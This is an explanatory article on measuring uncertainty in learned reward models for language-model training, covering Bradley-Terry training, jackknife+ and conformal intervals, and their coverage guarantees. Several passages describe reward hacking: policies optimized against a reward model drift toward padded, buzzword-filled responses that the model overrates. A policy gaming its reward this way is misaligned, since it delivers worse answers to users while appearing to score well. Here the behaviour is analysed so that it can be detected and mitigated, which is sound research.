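# Uncertainty Quantification for Learned Reward Models: Leave-One-Out Intervals, Ensembles and Exchangeability

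## What is a learned reward model, and what would it mean to know how uncertain it is?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models train reward models on human judgments, or on the judgments of another AI system, because people cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training. The estimate is often wrong, especially for responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and users cannot tell from the number alone when it is wrong.

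Uncertainty quantification attaches a margin of error to a prediction. Two families of methods could do this for a reward model's scores. One, which includes the jackknife+, builds an interval from the errors a model makes on examples left out of its training. The other trains an ensemble of reward models and uses the spread of their scores as the margin. How well either works depends on how reward models learn and where they go wrong.

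### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two responses and which response a judge preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

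Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns a gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers y to y′:

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen; a lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the judge chose and y⁻ is the other. A comparison's term in this average is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

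The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. The InstructGPT team chose one by shifting the scores so that responses written by its own labelers averaged 0. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that this arbitrary zero point complicates measuring uncertainty, because two reward models can give the same response very different scores and still agree on every comparison.

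### What happens when a policy chases the score

The language model that produces the responses is the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, and maximize

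E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates a response by 3β, that response therefore gains a factor of e³, about twenty, relative to correctly scored responses.

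Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of such errors. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the "gold" score from the large model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Overoptimization means pushing a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising. In these experiments the KL penalty only had the same effect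 as stopping early, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

The fall in the true score matters more here than the gap between the two curves. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The true score still rises, only more slowly than the proxy score, so noise of the same size everywhere cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the training distribution, where patterns that the reward model learned no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will pass the point where that is true.

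More comparisons postpone this problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. This gives developers a rule for how far to optimize a policy overall, but it doesn't identify which of the policy's responses have reliable scores.

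Suppose a user asks how to reset a tripped circuit breaker. One response gives three correct steps and scores 2.1. Another runs to forty lines of bold headings and repeated reassurance, and scores 3.4. The training data contain thousands of responses like the short one, and the model's scores for those are usually within 0.3 of what judges would give. The data contain nothing like the long one, whose true score could as easily be 0 as 5. Best-of-2 selection keeps the long response because it compares only the two scores, without accounting for how uncertain each one is.

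Reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GRPO, which rescales scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. The prompt asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8.0, and a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20.0, which raises the average of the four responses to 9.0. Rescaling gives the good answer a value of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so the update makes the policy less likely to produce the better response.

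### Noise in the judgments and gaps in the data

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. If annotators split 50–50 between two short poems because their tastes differ, a thousand more annotators would split the same way. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, so more data would reduce it. For example, if two proofs use a notation that appears nowhere in the training data, the reward model has no basis for predicting which one is preferred, even though competent judges might all prefer the same one.

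The predicted probability may be 50% for both pairs, so it cannot separate them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, gives the standard decomposition. Let p_θ be the preference probability under parameter setting θ, and let θ range over all the settings that remain plausible after training. The variance of the label is then

Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)],

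with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part after it. For the poems, every plausible setting gives 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part 0.25. For the proofs, suppose half the plausible settings give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The total is again 0.25, but now about 0.20 of it is epistemic.

The aleatoric share is large in practice. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The plain Bradley–Terry model attributes all of this noise to the judge's choice, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. That is a modeling decision, and *RewardUQ* notes that some researchers put noise in the score as well.

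Neither kind of uncertainty covers mistakes that all the judges share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among models and aleatoric uncertainty by disagreement among annotators, then assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by some function of the two. If every annotator overlooks the same subtle bug in a program, the annotators agree, the models agree, and the score is still wrong. Intervals and ensembles address what judges would say, not whether they are right. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, accordingly lists label error from the limits of human judgment separately from the reward model's own generalization error.

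### What an interval has to do

Suppose for the moment that each response has a true numerical grade Y, such as the average rating from a panel. Let X stand for the prompt and response together, and C(X) for the interval that a method returns. The most common requirement is marginal coverage. At the 90% level it reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9,

where the probability averages over everything random, including which response comes up for scoring. Conditional coverage asks for the same probability at each input separately: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x.

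Overall coverage can differ widely from coverage on a particular kind of response. Suppose 80% of responses are ordinary and 20% are unusual, and a method puts the same margin of one point around every score. The intervals contain the true grade for 99% of the ordinary responses and 54% of the unusual ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90, as required, even though the intervals miss the true grade for nearly half of the unusual responses. If optimization then shifts the policy until 80% of its responses are unusual, overall coverage drops to 63%, though neither the reward model nor the margin has changed.

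Conditional coverage would rule this out, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the known result that, where inputs vary continuously, a method that achieves conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. This is because the true grade might jump at one input that never appears in the sample, and no amount of data from other inputs can exclude the jump. Text is not continuous, but the same prompt and response almost never recur, so the practical difficulty is much the same.

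*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how to achieve coverage within each of several groups by calibrating the margin separately for each one. In the example above, this would widen the intervals for unusual responses until they too reached 90% coverage. However, someone has to define the groups in advance, and a policy under optimization may well exploit a weakness that nobody anticipated.

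Discrimination means that intervals are wider where errors are larger. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020), a paper on intervals for deep networks, requires both discrimination and coverage, and neither implies the other. The fixed one-point margin has marginal coverage but no discrimination. Intervals that are all ten times too narrow can rank responses perfectly by reliability and still rarely contain the true value. In this field, a local measure of uncertainty needs to track the size of the error from one input to the next, and three uses depend on this.

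One use of an uncertainty estimate is choosing what to label. If a developer can pay for a thousand new comparisons, they should go to pairs like the proofs rather than pairs like the poems. Another use is penalizing doubtful scores by subtracting some multiple of the uncertainty before passing the reward to the policy. Correctly ranking scores by uncertainty isn't enough for this, because the amount subtracted has to be on the same scale as the scores.

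The remaining use, sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge, has direct evidence to support it. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two responses and estimates epistemic uncertainty from how far the pair lies from the training data. On two benchmarks, the model was less accurate when this uncertainty was higher. They sent the uncertain pairs to a slower language model that reasons before judging, which improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. They ignored aleatoric uncertainty when choosing pairs, reasoning that a better judge can do little about a real split in preferences.

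### Exchangeability

Guarantees of marginal coverage usually rest on one assumption about the data. Data points are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. In symbols, Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_τ(1), …, Z_τ(n))

for every permutation τ of the numbers 1 to n. For an interval, the list has to include the new test point as well as the old data.

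Suppose we have a finished reward model and 99 graded responses that played no part in its training. We sort the model's errors on those responses and use the 90th smallest as the margin for a new response. If all 100 responses are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 90/100. This holds however bad the reward model is, though a bad model produces a wide margin.

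Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a developer picks one annotator at random, who may be strict or lenient, to grade a random batch of responses. The grades are not independent, because a low first grade suggests a strict annotator and makes a low second grade more likely. They are still exchangeable, because any ordering of the same grades is equally likely. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) makes the general point that averaging several distributions under which the data are independent preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence.

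Independence alone does not give exchangeability. If 99 responses come from last year's policy and the hundredth from this year's, all 100 may be independent, but the last one is recognizably different, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Pan and colleagues prove marginal coverage for their intervals assuming that the calibration data and a new response from the policy are exchangeable. But they want intervals because a policy in training moves toward responses unlike those in the data.

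## How do leave-one-out predictive intervals work, and what do they guarantee?

Statisticians call the method with 99 held-out responses split conformal prediction. Its drawback is that the 99 grades used to set the margin can't also train the model. Leave-one-out methods use every grade for both purposes. They train the model many times, each time leaving out one graded response and measuring the model's error on it.

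Calculating this kind of error requires a number to compare with the score, so we assume that people rate each response from 0 to 10 instead of choosing between responses. Let Xᵢ be a prompt and response, Yᵢ its rating, and μ̂ the reward model trained on all n rated responses. Let Xₙ₊₁ be a new prompt and response, and Yₙ₊₁ its rating. The target coverage is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%.

### From training errors to the jackknife+

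The simplest interval uses the model's errors on its own training data, known as training residuals:

μ̂(Xₙ₊₁) ± q⁺{|Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)|}.

Here q⁺ is the k-th smallest of the n values, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The formula uses n + 1 instead of n to count the new response along with the old ones. If k is larger than n, the interval is infinitely wide, so nine ratings are enough for a finite interval at the 90% level but not at 95%.

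This interval is usually too narrow. Training pulls the model's predictions toward these ratings, so the model's errors are smaller on them than on new responses. If a network memorizes its training ratings, its residuals are zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

The jackknife, which dates back to the 1950s, avoids this problem. For each response i, it trains a model μ̂₋ᵢ on all the other responses and computes the leave-one-out residual Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|. The interval is

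μ̂(Xₙ₊₁) ± q⁺{Rᵢ}.

The residuals come from models trained on n − 1 responses, but the center of the interval comes from a model trained on all n. This difference matters little unless a single rating strongly affects the predictions, in which case the errors of the leave-one-out models are a poor guide to the errors of the full model.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, proposed combining each residual with the same leave-one-out model's prediction for the new response. The jackknife+ interval is

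[ q⁻{μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) − Rᵢ}, q⁺{μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) + Rᵢ} ],

where q⁻ takes the k-th smallest value with k equal to α(n + 1) rounded down. A more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax, starts from the lowest and highest of the leave-one-out predictions:

[ minᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) − q⁺{Rᵢ}, maxᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) + q⁺{Rᵢ} ].

All three jackknife methods train about n models. CV+ reduces the number by dividing the data into K equal groups, or folds, and leaving out a whole fold at a time. If S(i) is the fold that contains response i, then Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋S(i)(Xᵢ)| and the interval is

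[ q⁻{μ̂₋S(i)(Xₙ₊₁) − Rᵢ}, q⁺{μ̂₋S(i)(Xₙ₊₁) + Rᵢ} ].

With K = n, this is the jackknife+. With a smaller K, each model trains on less data, so the residuals tend to be slightly larger and the interval slightly wider.

### An example with nine ratings

Suppose a developer has nine rated responses and wants an 80% interval for the rating of a tenth, so α = 0.2. A model trained on all nine predicts a rating of 6.0 for the tenth. The developer then trains nine more models, leaving out a different one of the nine rated responses each time.

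| Response left out | Its rating | Prediction for it | Residual R | Prediction for the new response | Prediction − R | Prediction + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
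| 7 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The jackknife+ interval is [4.4, 7.7]. The lower end is the 2nd smallest number in the "Prediction − R" column, since 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the upper end is the 8th smallest number in the "Prediction + R" column, since 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The 8th smallest residual is 1.5, so the jackknife gives 6.0 ± 1.5, or [4.5, 7.5]. The minmax interval runs from 5.1 − 1.5 to 6.9 + 1.5, or [3.6, 8.4]. If the full model's 8th smallest training residual were 0.7, the interval from training residuals would be only [5.3, 6.7].

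The jackknife+ interval is wider than the jackknife's here because some ratings strongly influence the prediction. Response 6 was rated much lower than expected from the other eight, and removing it raises the prediction for the new response from 6.0 to 6.9. The jackknife does not account for this change and would put the same margin of 1.5 around the prediction for any other new response.

### What the methods guarantee without assumptions about the model

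Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval contains the new rating with probability at least 1 − 2α, and the minmax interval with probability at least 1 − α. Both results require the n + 1 data points to be exchangeable and the training algorithm to be symmetric, meaning that the order of the training data does not affect the resulting model. Under these conditions, the results hold for any distribution of ratings and any model, however inaccurate.

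The jackknife has no such guarantee. Barber and colleagues show this with an artificial algorithm, and a simplified version of it works as follows. Every true rating is 0, and a model trained on n responses predicts 0 for those responses and n for any other. With nine ratings, each leave-one-out model is trained on eight responses and predicts 8 for the one left out, so every residual is 8. The full model predicts 9 for any new response, so the jackknife interval is always 9 ± 8, or [1, 17], which excludes the true rating of 0. The jackknife+ uses the leave-one-out predictions of 8 and gives [0, 16], which contains the true rating.

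The proof for the jackknife+ compares the data points in pairs. It uses the nine rated responses and the new one, and assumes that the new one's rating is known. For each pair among the ten, a model is trained on the other eight and tested on the pair. The response with the larger error "beats" the other, and a response is "strange" if it beats at least eight of the other nine.

At most three of the ten responses can be strange. A strange response beats all the others except at most one. In any pair of strange responses, at least one fails to beat the other, because a tie counts as a win for neither. Three strange responses form three pairs, which is possible if each fails to beat one other. Four would form six pairs and need at least six such failures, but they can have at most four in total.

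The data are exchangeable, and symmetry makes the model for each pair depend only on which eight responses it was trained on, so the new response is no more likely to be strange than any other. Its probability of being strange is therefore at most 3/10.

The new response is strange whenever its true rating falls outside the interval. Suppose the rating is 8.0, above the upper end of 7.7. It exceeds eight of the nine values in the "Prediction + R" column, so eight of the leave-one-out models have a larger error on the new response than on the response they left out. The pairwise comparisons that include the new response use these same models, so the new response beats eight others and is strange. The same argument applies to a rating below the lower end, so the interval misses with probability at most 30%. In general, at most 2α(n + 1) − 1 of the n + 1 points can be strange, which gives the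 guarantee of 1 − 2α.

The proof for the minmax interval uses a stricter rule for wins, under which response i beats j only if i's smallest error across its pairings is larger than j's error when paired with i. The strange response whose smallest error is lowest cannot beat any other strange response, so its eight wins must be against responses that are not strange. At most two of the ten can then be strange, so coverage is at least 80%.

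Symmetry restricts how developers can train a model. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, note that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is symmetric if it draws training points uniformly at random. A schedule that always trains on the oldest ratings first violates symmetry. Split conformal prediction avoids this restriction because the calibration data play no part in training.

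CV+ has almost the same guarantee as the jackknife+. For any number of folds, its coverage is at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 10,000 ratings and a target of 90%, this lower bound is 78.6%.

### Is the factor of 2 real?

A 90% jackknife+ interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. Barber and colleagues show that closing this gap requires further assumptions. In the ten-response example, three responses can be strange at once if each beats one of the other two, as in rock-paper-scissors, and all three beat the remaining seven.

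Their construction produces such circles with random data. About a 2α fraction of the responses are hard, and the model underrates them by varying amounts. The others are easy, and the model predicts their ratings exactly. Removing a training point can flip the sign of a term in the model, so a hard response has a large error under about half of the leave-one-out models and a small error under the rest. A hard new response therefore has a larger error than all of the easy responses and about half of the hard ones, whatever its features, so the interval misses it nearly every time. If the hard responses had a fixed order of difficulty, the interval would miss only about half of them.

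With this construction, coverage is at most 1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n). For a million training points and α = 0.1, it therefore lies between 80% and about 82%. The algorithm was designed to make coverage poor, though, and coverage in ordinary problems is usually much closer to the target.

Barber and colleagues tested this by fitting linear models to simulated data, using 100 training points, between 5 and 200 features, and a coverage target of 90%. With fewer features than data points, the jackknife and jackknife+ both covered about 90% of new values and gave intervals of nearly the same width. At 100 features, the jackknife's coverage fell to about 50%. Least squares then has as many coefficients as data points, so it fits the training data exactly, and its predictions can change a lot when one point changes. The jackknife+ stayed near 90% with only slightly wider intervals, and the minmax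 method covered more than its target throughout. The interval from training residuals had zero coverage from 100 features upward, because all the residuals were zero.

The jackknife worked again with many more than 100 features. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data exactly, and the team used the smallest one, which is stable again. Reward models also usually have far more parameters than training ratings. This result shows that the excess alone doesn't make the jackknife fail, but it doesn't show that a large neural network is stable.

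The team also used three real data sets, on crime rates, blog comments and use of medical services. They trained ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks on 200 points at a time. The jackknife and jackknife+ both came very close to 90% coverage. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies these intervals to fast approximations of expensive simulations, also notes that jackknife+ coverage tends to be close to 1 − α. These models are much smaller and simpler than a language reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the intervals would cover for one.

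### How stability improves the guarantee

The failures above all involve predictions that change a great deal when one training point is missing. An algorithm is stable if this rarely happens. In the definition that Barber and colleagues use, the condition is

P(|μ̂(Xₙ₊₁) − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ν.

If removing one rating changes the prediction for a new response by more than ε with probability at most ν, then widening the jackknife interval by ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 2√ν. Under the same condition, widening the jackknife+ interval by 2ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν.

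For instance, suppose a reward model scores each response by averaging the ratings of the five most similar responses in a collection of 50,000. Removing one rating at random can change a given score only if that rating is among the five, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Here ε = 0 and ν = 0.0001, so a 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of at least 88% with the jackknife and 86% with the jackknife+, even if the scores are inaccurate.

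The square root makes the requirement strict. For the stability result to improve on the 80% coverage that a 90% jackknife+ interval guarantees, 4√ν must be less than 0.1, so ν must be below about 1 in 1,600. Training a neural network usually involves random choices, so if each retraining uses a new random seed, the predictions can change because of the seed as well as the missing rating.

A model can be stable outside its training data without being stable on it. The five-neighbor model is stable for new responses but not for the responses in its collection, because each of those is its own nearest neighbor. The jackknife therefore works for such a model, while the interval from training residuals can still be far too narrow.

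Experiments generally can't confirm that a training algorithm is stable. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, cite a proof by Kim and Barber that a test that certifies stability without further assumptions can do little better than chance at detecting it. Ridge regression and some methods that average many models are stable by construction, but most modern training algorithms are too complicated to analyze. The unconditional 1 − 2α guarantee is therefore a useful fallback for a neural reward model.

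### Coverage for the training set in hand

The guarantees so far average over every training set that a developer might have collected. But a developer usually trains one reward model and uses it to score millions of responses, so training-conditional coverage matters more: the coverage for new responses given that particular training set.

Average coverage can differ greatly from coverage for a particular training set. A method could cover every new response for 90% of possible training sets and none for the other 10%. Its average coverage would be 90%, but a developer whose training set is in that 10% would have intervals that always miss.

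Split conformal prediction largely rules this out. Once the model is fixed, its errors on the calibration responses are independent draws if the data are independent, so their quantiles settle down as the calibration set grows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the miss rate is at most

α + √(log(1/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of calibration responses. With 1,000 of them and α = 0.1, a developer can be 99% confident that the interval misses at most 14.8% of new ratings. Bian and Barber prove a similar result for CV+ with large folds, although the miss rate may be close to 2α instead of α.

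They also prove that no such guarantee holds for the jackknife+ without further assumptions. Each response helps to train the models that produce the other residuals, so the residuals are not independent even after training. In their counterexample, the algorithm gives every input a position on a dial and adds up the positions. When a leave-one-out model scores the response it left out, the total is always the sum over the whole training set. If this sum falls in a certain part of the dial, which happens for about a fraction α of training sets, every residual is small. For a new response, the models' totals are spread around the dial and most of their predictions are badly wrong, so the intervals from these training sets miss almost every new response.

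This algorithm is as artificial as the earlier ones, but Bian and Barber found a milder version of the problem in ordinary regression. They fitted a linear model with almost no regularization to 500 training points, using 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 features, and ran 200 trials for each number of features. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the jackknife+ intervals missed close to 10% of new values in each trial. With 500 features, where the fit is unstable, the miss rate varied widely and was well above 10% for a large fraction of the training sets. Split conformal prediction stayed near 10% throughout, while CV+ with 20 folds missed far fewer than 10% in the unstable case.

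Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, show that the jackknife's coverage given the training set approaches its target if the algorithm is stable and its errors stay bounded. The model need not converge to the true ratings, and the number of features can grow with the data. However, they assume that the noise in the ratings is continuous and does not depend on the input. This excludes whole-number ratings and responses on which annotators disagree more than usual.

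Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, remove both restrictions. With whole-number ratings, they need to widen the interval slightly, by an amount that can shrink to zero as the data grow. They also show that the jackknife and jackknife+ become equivalent for stable algorithms, and that the jackknife requires stability in most cases. The jackknife+ is still safer because it keeps its average guarantee even if the algorithm is unstable.

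These results mostly concern the limit of large samples. For a finite sample, Liang and Barber bound the jackknife+ miss rate by treating m imaginary extra ratings as a test set. Their bound requires the model's predictions to change little when those ratings are added to its training data. With at least 1,000 training ratings, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on a 90% interval's miss rate is 24% before adding a term for instability. A larger m reduces the 24% but requires the predictions to stay nearly the same after a larger change in the training data. For split conformal prediction, 1,000 calibration ratings gave a bound of 14.8% with no stability requirement.

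### When leave-one-out is worth the extra training

The methods differ most in how many models they train. In the table, n is the total number of ratings and m is the number that split conformal prediction holds out.

| Method | Models to train | Ratings per model | Models that must score each new response | Coverage for most training sets, without assuming stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | n − m | 1 | close to 1 − α if m is large |
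| Jackknife | n + 1 | n − 1, and n for the full model | 1 | no guarantee |
| Jackknife+ | n | n − 1 | n | no guarantee |
| CV+ | K | n − n/K | K | close to 1 − 2α or better if the folds are large |

Suppose a reward model has 20,000 training ratings and takes one hour to train on one processor. The jackknife+ would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years, on that processor, while CV+ with ten folds would take about ten hours and split conformal prediction about one. After training, putting intervals around the 64 candidates in a best-of-64 selection would require all 20,000 jackknife+ models to score every candidate, for a total of 1.28 million evaluations per prompt, compared with 640 for CV+.

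In return, the jackknife+ loses almost no training data. In experiments by Barber and colleagues, its intervals were typically narrower than those of ten-fold CV+, which in turn were narrower than those of split conformal prediction. But those experiments used only 200 data points, and split conformal prediction held out half of them. A developer with 20,000 ratings could hold out 1,000 and still train on 95% of the data. The model would probably lose little, because the benefit of more comparisons grew slowly in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues.

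Full conformal prediction also avoids holding out data, and it guarantees 1 − α coverage. For each new response, it adds the response to the training data with each possible rating in turn, retrains the model, and keeps the ratings whose errors are not unusually large. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that a general version doesn't need a symmetric algorithm, but it then requires computing over every ordering of the data, and ten responses already have 3.6 million orderings. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) notes that the standard version can also take more computation than the jackknife, which is one reason practitioners have avoided it.

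For a large reward model with plenty of ratings, split conformal prediction is the sensible default, and CV+ is an option if the developer can train the model a few more times. Leave-one-out makes more sense when ratings are scarce and the model takes little compute to train. A hospital might have 200 answers rated by specialists and fit a ridge regression to features from an existing language model. Holding out half of those ratings could noticeably weaken the model, but with ridge regression the hospital can calculate all 200 leave-one-out residuals from a single fit. For models without this shortcut, *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) builds jackknife+ and minmax intervals from approximations to the leave-one-out models.

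## Do leave-one-out intervals widen where the model is more likely to be wrong?

Leave-one-out intervals mostly don't widen where the model is more likely to be wrong. The jackknife interval has the same width for every response. The jackknife+ interval's width can vary, but only as much as the leave-one-out models' predictions differ from each other, and with a large training set those predictions are usually almost identical.

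### Why the width barely changes

The jackknife's margin, q⁺{Rᵢ}, is computed from the training ratings, so it doesn't depend on the new response x. In the example with nine ratings, it is 1.5 for both a three-step answer about a circuit breaker and forty lines of bold headings. *Discriminative Jackknife* points out that intervals of constant width can't discriminate between responses where the model is more likely to be wrong and those where it is less likely to be.

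The jackknife+ takes quantiles of μ̂₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ, which Barber and colleagues rewrite as

μ̂(x) + (μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − μ̂(x)) ± Rᵢ.

Only the term in parentheses, the shift caused by leaving out rating i, can make the width depend on x. If no shift is larger than s, each end of the interval lies within s of the matching end of the jackknife interval, so the two widths differ by at most 2s. In the nine-rating example, the leave-one-out predictions varied widely, from 5.1 to 6.9, and the interval was 3.3 points wide. If all nine models had made the same prediction, it would have been 3.0 points wide.

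The shifts shrink as the data grow. Removing one of n ratings amounts to lowering its weight in the training loss by 1/n, so if the predictions respond smoothly to the weights, each shift is roughly proportional to 1/n. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 ratings to fit a linear model to 4,096 features from a language model, and the linear model's errors are typically about one point. For an average new response, a typical shift is then about √4096/60,000, or 0.001 points. A very unusual response might have shifts ten times as large, but they would still change the width of a 90% interval by less than 1%.

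In the five-neighbor model from the previous section, at most five of the 60,000 leave-one-out predictions for a new response differ from the full model's. Suppose the five nearest neighbors are rated 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10. The model's score of 5.4 is little better than a guess, yet the jackknife+ interval is about as narrow as it would be if all five were rated 5.

Stability therefore brings jackknife+ coverage close to its target by making the leave-one-out models nearly the same. But the differences between these models are the only local information in the interval, so stability also makes the interval's width worse at showing where the model is more likely to be wrong. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients with incomplete records, notes that the jackknife+ half-length varies from patient to patient through the leave-one-out models' predictions.

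### Neural networks add random variation

Training a neural network with a new random seed also shifts its leave-one-out predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits a model's output into its expected value and a noise term. The expected value is taken over the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The noise can be much larger than the effect of leaving out one rating.

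Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, using ten random seeds, and tested whether the image detectably changed the loss on each test image. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69, while an effect usually counts as detectable only below 0.05. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the order of the data lowered the average to 0.49 for the same network. The average was 0.78 for a larger network fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. A few pairs of training and test images did show consistent effects. One rating among 60,000 would normally matter even less than one image among 500, so the effect of a single rating on a reward model is probably also hard to detect. *Training Data Attribution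 via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports that retraining noise often hides the effect of a single example.

If each leave-one-out model is trained with its own random seed, the spread of their predictions no longer shrinks like 1/n. The spread may also be larger for unfamiliar responses, so the jackknife+ interval could widen where the model is more likely to be wrong. But the predictions of a few networks trained on all the data with different seeds would vary in much the same way, without requiring 60,000 training runs.

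The interval also widens only slowly as this disagreement grows. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, which gives a 90% margin of 1.64. If the predictions for one response vary across seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, its margin grows only to about 1.84. A standard deviation of one point across seeds raises it to 2.31.

Developers can remove this noise by fixing the seed and the order of the data. *MAGIC* (2025) studies this setting, in which a model's outputs change only when the weights on its training data change. If the outputs change smoothly with those weights, the shifts become tiny again and the interval width is nearly constant.

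### The jackknife standard error

Statisticians also use leave-one-out models to estimate a standard error, which measures how much a prediction would vary if the developer had collected a different training set of the same size. Its square is

SE(x)² = ((n − 1)/n) · Σᵢ (μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − μ̄(x))²,

where μ̄(x) is the average of the n leave-one-out predictions for x. The jackknife interval takes a quantile of the residuals, while this formula adds up the squared effects of all the deletions at x.

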